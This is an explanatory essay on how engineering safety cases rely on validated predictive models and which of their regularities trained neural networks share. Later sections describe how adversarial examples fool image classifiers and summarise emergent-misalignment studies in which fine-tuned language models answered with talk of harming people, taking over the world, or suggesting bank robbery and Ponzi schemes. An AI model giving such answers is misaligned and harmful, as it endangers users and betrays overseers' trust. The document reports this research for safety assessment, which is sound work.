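# Validated predictive models in engineering safety cases, and what neural networks offer in their place

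## What a safety case claims and why testing alone cannot support it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Developers in nuclear power, aviation, transport and defence write one before a major decision, such as licensing a plant, and a regulator or other independent reviewer examines it. Much of the evidence consists of predictions, because the case has to cover accidents that nobody can stage on the real system. Engineers make these predictions with predictive models, which are formulas or simulations that describe how a system will behave under untested conditions. Neural networks now do safety-critical work, and some AI developers have adopted safety cases too, which raises the question of what could take the place of predictive models in safety cases for neural networks.

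### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, which states the conditions under which the case holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

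The safety case for a pressurised water reactor might claim that if a main coolant pipe breaks, the metal cladding around the fuel stays intact. This claim depends on four smaller ones: sensors register the falling pressure; emergency pumps start within a set number of seconds; the pumps deliver a set flow of water; and that flow, arriving at that moment, keeps the cladding below the temperature at which it fails. Engineers can test the sensors and the pumps on the plant itself. They will not break a main pipe on a running power reactor to check the last claim, so the evidence for it is a calculation, together with reasons to trust the calculation.

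British nuclear engineers formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, assurance had mostly meant following specific design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s turned opinion in several industries against that approach, because a developer could follow every rule without assessing the safety of the whole system. Critics complain that a good safety case is very hard to write or review, and that a bad one gives false comfort. There is little hard evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, though most practitioners think they work.

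Test results belong in a safety case, but they are rarely enough to support it on their own. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because the test aircraft did not crash.

### How much a failure-free test proves

The usual target for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, or one per billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at exactly that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over a 30-year life, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The figure comes from *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), which then examines what a tester could learn from running a system without seeing it fail.

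Suppose the system fails at random at some constant but unknown rate λ. The chance that it survives a test of t₀ hours is then e^(−λt₀). Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian inference, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about λ and revises it in the light of the data. To represent an observer who knows nothing, they gave every value of λ equal weight. After a failure-free test, the revised belief about λ has density t₀e^(−λt₀), and averaging the chance of survival over that belief gives

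P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing, which takes a little over 114,000 years. This way of representing ignorance is debatable, but classical statistics gives answers within about a factor of ten of these, and the gap between feasible and required testing is many factors of ten.

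Testing many copies of a system at once can still take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They asked how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure, which would itself be very weak statistical evidence. With one copy on test, the wait is over a million years. With ten copies, about as many as budgets usually allow for such expensive equipment, it is 114,155 years, and with 10,000 copies it is 114 years.

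For modest reliability targets, engineers routinely fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. The returns diminish, however, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rare ones remain. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total time on test was 22 times the mean time to failure achieved after 40 failures, and 70 times that achieved after 130. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for six experimental programs to the aviation target. They estimated that finding the last fault that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, assuming the trend continued that far.

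Testing is more practical when a tester can run through inputs much faster than the system receives them in service. A flight control computer takes in ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at operating speed saves no time. If a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula would require only 1.3 years of testing, but they doubted that many real-time systems fit this description. Computers have since become far cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their own paper, accepted that very extensive testing on emulators had become feasible. Other doubts then limit what testing can show, such as whether the test equipment reproduces real operation and whether the procedure for judging outputs is correct.

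The retrospective also corrected a common misreading of the 1993 paper. Later writers had credited it with a hard numerical limit, often a probability of failure on demand (the chance that a protection system fails when it is called on to act) of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had claimed no such limit. The 1993 paper does report a figure of 10⁻⁴, but it came from a British nuclear guideline on the best value anyone might assume for safety-critical software. They had argued that the limit depends on the system, the evidence one can collect about it and what engineers already know about similar systems. A nuclear protection system can in principle be a few lines of code, while air traffic control is a vast distributed network, so a single limit for both would be absurd. Meanwhile, requirements have become harder to demonstrate. The protection system of Sizewell B,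 a British reactor, needed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷, and the one for the later UK EPR design needed 10⁻⁹.

### What prior knowledge adds

The even-odds result assumes an observer who knows nothing about the system except that it has not failed yet. Real assessors know more, from sources such as formal analyses of the code, earlier operation, the record of similar systems, and improvements in how developers work (Salako, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*).

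After a short failure-free test, nearly all of an observer's confidence in a system comes from what they believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered a system that must have a 50 per cent chance of surviving a million hours, and that has run for a thousand hours without failure. For one plausible shape of prior belief, the observer had to give the system a 45.8 per cent chance of surviving the million hours before the test to reach 50 per cent after it.

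A good track record does not easily supply such a prior either. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the next system still has about a one in twelve chance of missing its target.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a more careful way of combining prior knowledge with a test. The assessor commits only to the part of the prior belief that the evidence supports, and takes the worst case over everything else. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives such worst-case probabilities of future failure-free operation. A simple version shows how it works. Let the assessor be 90 per cent sure that the system contains no fault that could ever make it fail, and let the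 assessor say nothing about how bad it might be otherwise. After n failure-free hours, the chance of another 10n is at least the smallest value of

(0.9 + 0.1x¹¹) / (0.9 + 0.1x),

where x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the test. The minimum is about 0.93, at x ≈ 0.78. It corresponds to a system that fails on average once in four test lengths, often enough to matter later and seldom enough to have slipped through. The observer who knew nothing would have put the same chance at one in eleven. If the assessor is only 50 per cent sure of a fault-free system, the guarantee falls to about 0.60.

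*Assurance of AI Systems* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also suggests that, with strong prior confidence, n failure-free hours can support a claim about, for example, another 10n hours. This allows bootstrapping, in which flight tests without failures justify a first period of service, and a failure-free record in that period justifies a longer one. The approach seems too optimistic only if the underlying model is wrong, which it can be. The standard calculations treat successive tests as independent, and Salako warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can make the resulting claims dangerously optimistic.

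 The bootstrapping argument is therefore only as good as the assumption of independence behind it.

Aviation authorities' certification guidance for airborne software set no numerical limit on errors, on the grounds that no available method gave trustworthy figures, and prescribed good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounted to requiring a very low failure rate and then accepting evidence that could not show it. Nonetheless, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report no accidents of modern aircraft in which the software failed to meet its safety requirements. The problems have been in the requirements themselves, as in the 737 MCAS crashes. This record helps support the approval of similar aircraft, but it was not available when the first one had to be approved.

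### Prediction and its vocabulary

Physical engineering has other sources of prior confidence. Designers work from a well-understood theory of how the system behaves, change little from one design to the next, and build for harsher conditions than the system will meet. Littlewood and Strigini note that building for harsher conditions helps only if behaviour varies continuously with an identifiable stress, which is not normally true of software. Where behaviour does vary this way, a prediction can cover conditions that no test reached, and engineers can use tests to check the prediction.

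In the pipe-break example, the prediction comes from a simulation code, a program that solves equations for the flow of water, steam and heat. Engineers verify the code by checking that it solves its equations correctly, and validate it by checking against experiments that the equations describe reality well enough for the intended use. (Software engineers use both words more broadly, and call a flight computer verified if it meets its specification.) The code's domain of validity is the range of pressures, flows and temperatures over which the experimental evidence shows that it predicts well enough. The margin is the difference between the predicted condition and the condition at which failure occurs, and it has to be larger than the error in the prediction. If the code predicts a peak cladding temperature of 900 °C and the cladding fails at 1,200 °C, the margin is 300 °C.

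### Trained networks and the demand for understanding

A neural network is also a formula, but nobody derived it from a theory of its task. It turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into numbers and passes them through layers of simple arithmetic governed by adjustable numbers called weights. Large networks have billions of weights. Training starts from more or less random weights. A program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. The developers choose the architecture, the examples and the measure of error, but they do not write down the rule by which the finished network tells a pedestrian from a shadow, nor can a person read such a rule off the weights.

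In their 2024 report, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that because testing cannot establish failure rates of one in a billion, it needs the support of "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, what its hazards are, how the design removes or reduces them, and how anyone can be sure that the developers carried this out correctly. They consider such understanding infeasible for trained networks at present, so they prefer to surround a network with simpler components that engineers can understand.

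Reactor operators judge the state of the core from a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, without following every atom. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin the idea that a model can leave things out, or even be strictly false, and still be true enough for its purpose. On that reading, near-complete understanding requires a description simple enough to reason with and accurate enough to support the decision. Neural network developers know every weight exactly and can rerun every calculation, but they mostly lack a simpler account from which to predict what the network will do with an input they have not tried.

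For physical systems, engineers build that simpler account from regularities that also hold in untested conditions, such as conservation laws. They add reference data (such as measured strengths of materials), simulation codes validated against experiment, and knowledge of failure mechanisms, the physical processes by which a part cracks, corrodes or melts.

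## Physical regularities that let engineers predict beyond their tests

### Conservation laws

The laws of conservation of energy, mass and momentum apply to every machine, including those that nobody has built yet. If a heated channel puts one megawatt into water flowing at 10 kilograms a second without boiling it, the water will leave about 24 °C warmer than it entered. An engineer can calculate this from the heat capacity of water without testing the channel.

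But conservation laws alone are rarely enough to make a prediction. The energy balance does not give the temperature of the channel wall, which depends on how easily heat passes from metal to water. Engineers calculate that with formulas fitted to experiments. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, call this combination a composite model, meaning a highly reliable theory with less reliable "embedded models" inside it. They write the theory as R(u, τ; r) = 0. Here u is the state of the system, such as its temperatures and velocities, and r is the scenario, such as its geometry and boundary conditions. The remaining term, τ, is a quantity that appears in the theory's equations but is not determined by them, such as the heat flow at the wall. The embedded model estimates it as τ ≈ τₘ(u; s, θ), where s is the set of conditions relevant to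 that model and θ is the set of constants fitted to data.

Extrapolation is possible because s and r can differ. A new reactor may be larger and more powerful than any test rig, so r is beyond past experience. But the heat transfer formula depends mainly on the speed, pressure and temperature of the water near the wall, and a rig can reproduce those. Oliver and colleagues require engineers to use each embedded model only within the range where they calibrated and tested it. The composite model can then predict beyond any of its tests. If an accident dries out the wall, a formula fitted to liquid water no longer applies, although the energy balance still does.

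### Continuity and monotonic response

In a continuous system, nearby conditions give nearby results, but to predict results between tests, engineers also need a limit on how steeply the output can change. If a beam sags 20 mm under 10 tonnes and 22 mm under 11, nobody expects it to sag 50 mm under 10.5, but continuity alone does not rule this out, because a continuous curve can rise very steeply between two test points. If the output changes by at most K for each unit of input, and the tests are a distance h apart, then no result between two tests can differ from the nearest test result by more than Kh/2. Physics often supplies such a limit. For example, a thick steel vessel cannot warm up faster than heat flows into it.

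Continuity mostly helps engineers predict results between tests, because the possible error grows with distance from the nearest test. A monotonic response, which always moves in the same direction as some stress increases, supports broader predictions. If a lifting hook holds 15 tonnes without damage, it will hold any smaller load applied in the same way, so one severe test covers every milder case. Margins work for the same reason. Littlewood and Strigini describe how designers of physical systems treat all their uncertainty about the match between design and reality as an additional stress that the structure must bear.

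The engineer has to identify the right stress and the direction in which changing it makes failure more likely. NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020) lists internal pressure as a load that can stabilise a thin cylinder, so a rocket tank that survives compression when pressurised may still buckle without that pressure. Strengthening one part of a structure can also make failure more likely. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the reinforcement sometimes redirects strain to another part that was never meant to take it.

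### Similarity between scales

Engineers often test a small model and scale up the results. This works if the model has the same shape as the real thing and the forces on it are in the same ratios. For flowing water, the ratios that usually matter are the Reynolds number, UL/ν, which measures inertia relative to viscosity, and the Froude number, U/√(gL), which measures inertia relative to gravity. Here U is the flow speed, L is a length, ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density, and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

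For example, engineers might use water to test a 1:10 model of a weir over which water flows at 3 metres a second. Because the model is ten times smaller, matching the Reynolds number requires ten times the full-scale speed, or 30 metres a second. Matching the Froude number requires 1/√10, or about 0.32, times the full-scale speed, which is 0.95 metres a second. The model cannot run at both speeds. A fluid with about 1/32 of water's kinematic viscosity would satisfy both conditions, but no practical liquid comes close.

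For flows with a free surface, hydraulic engineers usually match the Froude number, because gravity governs the waves. In a 1:10 model using the same fluid, the Reynolds number is then about 1/32 of the real one, so viscosity has too much influence. *Scale effects in physical hydraulic engineering models* (Heller, 2011) defines scale effects as the deviations that result from such mismatched force ratios, and reviews ways to avoid, compensate or correct for them.

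Engineers often justify the mismatch by arguing that the large-scale pattern of a fully turbulent flow hardly depends on the Reynolds number. If the water over the real weir is 5 metres deep, its Reynolds number is about 15 million and the model's is about 470,000, which is still well within the turbulent range. The argument would fail for a film of water a few millimetres deep, where viscosity and surface tension dominate. Engineers can test the argument by building models of several sizes and checking whether the scaled-up results agree, and later by measuring the finished structure. Reactor designers face similar conflicts when they scale down a cooling system for testing.

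### A few bulk properties for many atoms

A cubic centimetre of steel contains roughly 10²³ atoms, yet an engineer can calculate how a steel bracket bends from its shape, its load and two measured properties of the steel, its stiffness and how much it narrows when stretched. The atoms are so much smaller than the bracket that their individual arrangements average out. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013) uses information theory to track how the importance of microscopic parameters changes at larger scales. A few combinations of these parameters still affect what can be measured, while the rest matter little. The same pattern appears in many-parameter models from other sciences, which helps explain why such models can predict well.

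The averaging works only when the details being averaged are much smaller than the effect being predicted. Rocket designers often strengthen a thin shell with a grid of ribs, then calculate as if the ribs' stiffness were spread evenly over the surface. NASA's condition for doing this is that the ribs must be close together compared with the size of any buckle. With ribs 10 cm apart and buckles a metre across, the averaged shell is a fair substitute. The calculation won't predict buckling of the skin between two ribs. Strength is also harder to average than stiffness, because a fracture can start at a single flaw.

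### Where physics breaks the pattern

Small changes in a physical system can have large effects. A thin cylinder under compression barely changes shape until it suddenly buckles. After aircraft designers began using thin load-bearing shells in the late 1920s, researchers found that some cylinders buckled at as little as 10 per cent of the theoretical load, according to NASA. Results varied widely between nominally identical cylinders, even when the same person tested them.

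The theory had assumed a perfect cylinder. Von Kármán and Tsien showed that a shell has other, buckled states of equilibrium at much lower loads, and in 1950 Donnell and Wan extended the analysis to show how small imperfections in shape lower the buckling load. Designers had meanwhile started using knockdown factors, which reduce the theoretical load to the lower bound of the test results. If theory gives a buckling load of 1,000 kilonewtons and the weakest comparable cylinders buckled at 30 per cent of the theoretical load, the designer assumes 300 kilonewtons. Simulations that include carefully measured imperfections and uneven loading now generally come within 5 per cent of the measured buckling load. So buckling is predictable, but only with a model that includes details the classical theory left out. NASA considers the old factors too pessimistic for many modern shells, and the tests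 behind them did not cover composite cylinders.

Flutter is harder to approach safely. Air forces, elasticity and inertia combine to make a structure oscillate more and more violently. In flight tests, engineers shake the aircraft at increasing airspeeds and measure the damping, or how quickly the vibration dies away. They extrapolate the trend only as far as the next test speed. Kehoe (1995) warns in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* that damping trends still do not accurately predict stability at higher speeds, and that an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots.

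A test may also miss flutter if it does not shake the aircraft hard enough. In one 1950s programme that Kehoe describes, a pilot had pulsed the rudder without incident, but small rockets later set off flutter at a speed 5 knots lower. After two fatal crashes of the Lockheed Electra, NASA engineers tested a one-eighth-scale model in a wind tunnel. According to Plane & Pilot's *Fixing Flutter Is Nothing New*, they found that at certain speeds the engine and propeller wobbled three times a second, which matched the natural flutter frequency of the wings.

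Designers can move the flutter boundary, for instance by adding balancing weights to control surfaces, but they must keep the aircraft clear of it. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires large airliners to be free of flutter in normal conditions throughout their design envelope of speeds and altitudes, plus a margin of 15 per cent in equivalent airspeed, which is airspeed adjusted for air density. Aerodynamic forces grow with the square of equivalent airspeed, so this margin means about 32 per cent more force.

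Many structural steels are tough when warm and brittle when cold, and the change happens over a fairly narrow range of temperature. Tests at room temperature don't reveal this change. Engineers find the range by breaking notched bars with a swinging hammer at a series of temperatures and recording the energy each bar absorbs. They then choose a steel whose transition lies below the coldest temperature it will be used at. Neutron radiation raises the transition temperature, so reactor operators keep samples of the vessel steel inside the reactor and test them over the years.

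Turbulence breaks two of the regularities. Smooth, or laminar, flow in a pipe becomes turbulent at a Reynolds number of a few thousand. The laminar formula for the friction factor, 64/Re, gives 0.016 when extrapolated to a Reynolds number of 4,000, but the measured value in a smooth pipe is about 0.040, two and a half times as high. Turbulence also has no clear gap between scales, because it contains eddies of every size from the width of the pipe down to the point where viscosity damps them out. Engineers therefore use embedded models fitted to experiments for the eddies they cannot calculate, and those models need testing in each new type of flow.

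In all these cases, engineers know from a physical theory or a long record of tests whether to watch load, airspeed, temperature or Reynolds number. They can cross the boundary on purpose with cheap specimens or scale models, and keep the real system away from it.

### Why software has no such continuity

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that software lacks the continuity on which most such predictions depend. He was a computer scientist who had just resigned from a US government panel on computing for a proposed missile defence. He divided engineering products into analog systems, which are described by continuous functions, discrete systems, which have a finite number of stable states, and hybrids of the two. Analog systems contain "no hidden surprises" as long as their components stay within their normal operating range, which engineers can ensure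 by design and confirm by testing. Buckling shows that this claim is slightly too strong, although a buckling load is itself a limit of the operating range.

Before digital computers, discrete systems had so few states that engineers could test them all. Hybrid systems usually had only a few operating modes, and engineers could apply continuous mathematics within each. Computer circuits have vast numbers of states, but manufacturers build them from many copies of small subsystems, each simple enough to test exhaustively. Software also has vast numbers of states (a program that stores just ten 32-bit numbers has 2³²⁰, or about 10⁹⁶), but programmers seldom have reason to make it repetitive. Parnas concluded that better technology would not remove this difference.

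A simple counter shows the discontinuity. The largest number in a common 16-bit format is 32,767. If a program adds one to it without checking for overflow, the result is typically −32,768. A test at 32,766 would not reveal this.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that "continuity assumptions cannot be used in validating software", because software fails under specific, non-obvious combinations of events. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. With no identifiable stress to measure, a tester cannot show that one environment is harsher than another, so a good record in a seemingly harsher environment does not carry over to a milder one. Stress testing therefore helps find bugs in software but is a poor way to measure its reliability. Building the same functions in hardware does not help, because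 the difficulty comes from the complexity of the design, and equally complex circuits may be just as hard to validate.

### Modules, proof and simplicity

Engineers can divide software into modules small enough to analyse completely. If ten modules have 100 cases each, an analyst can check 1,000 cases instead of 10²⁰ combinations. This saves work only if the modules affect each other in a few well-understood ways. Parnas, an advocate of modular design, warned that interactions between modules still cause surprises and that the right division is hard to find. In 1977 he began rebuilding a US Navy program on these principles. The project was supposed to take two to four years but was still going in 1985, and he reported that the methods reduced errors without eliminating them. Engineers can enforce some of the separation physically, for example by running critical functions on dedicated computers.

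Mathematical proof is a more direct answer because it does not depend on continuity. A proof that a program meets its specification covers every input, including the one at which a counter overflows. Parnas had seen such proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no case where it had yet done so. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that the operating system core seL4, about 8,700 lines of C code, matches its specification. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code were correct.

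Littlewood and Strigini raised a deeper objection, which larger proofs do not remove. A proof is about a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. A bridge designer adds steel to allow for the same risk, but there is usually no equivalent safeguard against a wrong specification.

Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, doubted claims of extreme reliability but allowed one possible exception for systems so simple, with requirements so simple, that someone could argue they were completely correct. He suggested confining the safety-critical functions to a small, tightly controlled kernel and keeping everything else out of it. Judging whether a design is simple enough is hard, because the proposed measures of complexity in practice measure little more than size.

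Designers can also require less reliability from the software. The software-driven primary protection system of the Sizewell B reactor originally needed a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴. Littlewood reports that when critics doubted anyone could demonstrate this, analysts re-examined the safety case for the whole reactor and found that 10⁻³ would be enough. A tester can support that figure with 99 per cent confidence after about 4,600 realistic, independent demands without a failure, a tenth as many as the original target would have required.

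## Which of these regularities trained neural networks have

The arithmetic in most trained neural networks has no jumps, so a small enough change in the input produces only a small change in the output, as it does in a beam. Although a network is software, it differs in this respect from the counter that overflows at 32,767. Parnas's argument against ordinary programs is therefore not enough to determine which regularities networks have, and each one needs to be checked separately.

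### Conservation laws

Neural networks conserve certain quantities, but only during training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a survey that argues for a physics-like "mechanics" of learning, describes several of these conservation laws. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that its output is abx. Changing one weight affects the output in proportion to the other, so each training step moves a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a. If the steps are very small, a² − b² stays constant. Suppose a starts at 2 and b at 1, so a² − b² is 3. If the target output is 6x, training ends near a = 2.77 and b = 2.16, and a² − b² is still 3. In practice, training uses larger steps and random batches of data, which break such laws slightly and in predictable ways.

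An engineer can use the energy balance for a heated channel to calculate how warm the water will get. Nobody can predict the network's output from knowing that a² − b² is 3, because the difference would also be 3 if the data had followed −6x or 100x.

### Continuity and the Lipschitz constant

Mathematicians call the limit K on how much an output can change per unit of input the Lipschitz constant. For a network f, it is the smallest K for which

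|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. An analyst can find an upper bound by working out how much each layer can stretch a difference and multiplying the results. If each of eight layers can stretch a difference fivefold, the bound is 5⁸, or about 390,000. The true constant is usually much smaller, because the worst cases for successive layers rarely coincide, but calculating it exactly is impractical for a large network.

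A large K makes a continuity guarantee useless. Suppose a car brakes when its network gives "pedestrian" a score above 0.5, and the network scores a test photo at 0.9. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and K is 1,000, the score is certain to stay above 0.5 for any image within 0.4/1,000, or 0.0004, of the photo. An ordinary digital camera records brightness in steps of about 0.004, so the guarantee covers no other photo that the camera could take.

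The number of inputs makes this worse. The load on a beam can be a single number, so a tester can cover its range with evenly spaced values. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and testing every combination of just two values for each would take 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ tests. Engineers of physical systems avoid this problem when they have a theory showing that only a few variables matter.

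Szegedy and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a tiny change in a trained network's input can cause a large change in its output. They altered photos too slightly for a person to notice, and image classifiers that had labelled the originals correctly mislabelled the altered versions. Such inputs are now called adversarial examples. Other networks, including some trained on different images, also misclassified many of them.

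A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that many tiny changes add up. Suppose that near a given photo the network's raw score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker can raise the score by 5.9 by moving each pixel one brightness step in the direction that increases it. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.015, 388 times less. A tester who added only random noise would conclude that the network was very stable.

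Developers can make networks less sensitive to small changes in input by training them on adversarial examples, and for some networks it is possible to prove that no small change to one particular input is harmful. Neither method solves the general problem. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a paper from the US Department of Defense and its contractors, that small changes in input may produce "chaotic changes in output" and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee a network's behaviour.

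Language models have less continuity. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the smallest possible change to the text is to add, remove or replace one token. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and calculates continuously from there, but no text corresponds to the values between those lists. Choosing the output introduces another discontinuity. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one, and that token becomes part of the model's input. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499 and the software always picks the more likely one, a tiny shift in the probabilities can change the choice and therefore the rest of the answer.

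### Narrow training with broad effects

Engineers also rely on small design changes having limited effects. A designer who thickens one bracket does not expect to retest the whole aircraft. Developers often fine-tune a finished network, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and they want to know which earlier test results still hold.

Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that narrow fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour on subjects far from the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with responses that contained security flaws. The model then sometimes answered unrelated questions by talking about harming people or taking over the world. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. The rate of such answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein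 reported in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that it was 20 per cent on eight questions the original team selected afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Fine-tuning on data that doesn't involve code can also cause broad misalignment. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers and tested them on 44 questions. Incorrect answers in any field produced broad misalignment, and correct ones did not. One copy, fine-tuned on bad advice about car maintenance, answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Fine-tuning had much the same effect on a version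 of GPT-4o without safety training.

Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it for wrong answers without showing it any. Training on just 200 harmless examples suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code. Most of their bad data was synthetic, however. When they fine-tuned on data from real people, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned.

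In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, the effect varied between models and between training runs. They repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using secure code as the control and 240 new test prompts. GPT-4o again became misaligned. They trained the open models with two random seeds, which fix the random choices made during training. Only two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned than their controls with both seeds. Llama-3.1-70B scored 2.06 points worse than its control on a ten-point scale with one seed, but 0.99 points worse with the other, which was not statistically significant.

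Different data can produce a much larger effect in a similar model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. The two results come from different tests and are not directly comparable, but a developer can't tell how far the effects of fine-tuning will spread just from how narrow the data are.

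### What could play the part of load

If failures became steadily more likely as some measurable quantity rose, testers could push that quantity beyond anything expected in service, as they do with the load on a hook. The share of bad examples in the training data is one candidate. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. More insecure code led to more misaligned answers in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but only when the prompt set up a coding context. The DeepSeek models appeared aligned on the standard questions whatever the mixture, so a tester who used only those questions would have missed the monotonic response.

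The amount of training is another candidate. Schreiber and Goldstein tested copies of their models saved during the 40 steps of fine-tuning. In one DeepSeek run, alignment barely changed until step 8, then fell sharply. By step 8 the model had already learned 93 per cent of the coding task, so developers can benefit from stopping early. But the last safe copy of Qwen3-235B came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a limit measured on one run does not apply to the next. Shell designers handled similar scatter in buckling loads by designing to the lower bound of many tests.

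Both of these quantities describe how developers trained the network. For a network already in service, the most natural counterpart to load is how far an input lies from the training data. This is easy to measure for a single sensor. If the training readings stopped at 80 °C, a reading of 90 °C is 10 °C outside them. Text has no such scale. Counting changed tokens doesn't measure how far the meaning has moved, since adding "not" changes one token and can reverse the meaning, while a translation changes almost every token and keeps it. Large language models are also trained on trillions of tokens, which developers rarely publish.

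Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured the distance between prompts inside the network. They recorded the original model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) on the fine-tuning prompts and averaged them. They did the same for each of 822 test prompts, and defined distance as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. After fine-tuning, another language model scored the answers for "evilness". Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers to test prompts closer to the fine-tuning data consistently scored higher, and the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73. For the original models, it was −0.07. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

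This is evidence of a stress-like quantity that can be measured before fine-tuning starts, but it is far less informative than a load cell reading. The correlation is between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best result, so it is a weaker guide to any single prompt. It also concerns distance from a small fine-tuning dataset, and the dangerous prompts were the closer ones. A safety case would more often need to know what happens far from all the training data.

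Distance also failed to predict how misalignment shifted when Li and colleagues made small changes to prompts, by paraphrasing them or adding random tokens to the end. A more elaborate measure did better, but fitting it required the fine-tuned models' own scores, so they had to run the models first. Few testers would have thought to treat the format of the data as a stress, yet rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 per cent while keeping the content the same.

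### Similarity between small and large networks

Networks do have one good similarity rule, for choosing training settings. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Tuning it on a large network takes a lot of computation, so developers would like to tune it on a small one. But with ordinary settings, the best learning rate falls as layers get wider (contain more units), because each unit then adds up more inputs. If a training step shifts all the weights in a coordinated way, the sum changes 16 times as much in a layer 16 times as wide.

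Maximal update parametrization, which Greg Yang and colleagues developed, compensates for this. It gives the learning rate the form

η = η₀ × (width)ᶜ,

where theory supplies the exponent c, and it scales the starting weights to match. Each step then changes the network's internal activations by a similar amount at any width. A developer finds the best η₀ on a small network and uses it on a large one. In tests on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the best value hardly changed with width. Simon and colleagues compare this kind of analysis to the use of the Reynolds number for fluid flow. The theory strictly applies to infinitely wide networks, and it does not fully explain why the rule works so well at practical widths.

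Tests on small networks can identify a good way to train a large one, but they don't establish how it will behave. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, training on insecure code produced consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, so tests on small models would have given false reassurance. That threshold isn't universal, since Li and colleagues found their pattern in models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Like hydraulic engineers, AI developers can look for such scale effects by testing several sizes, provided they already know which behaviour to measure.

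### Predicting averages and predicting particular behaviour

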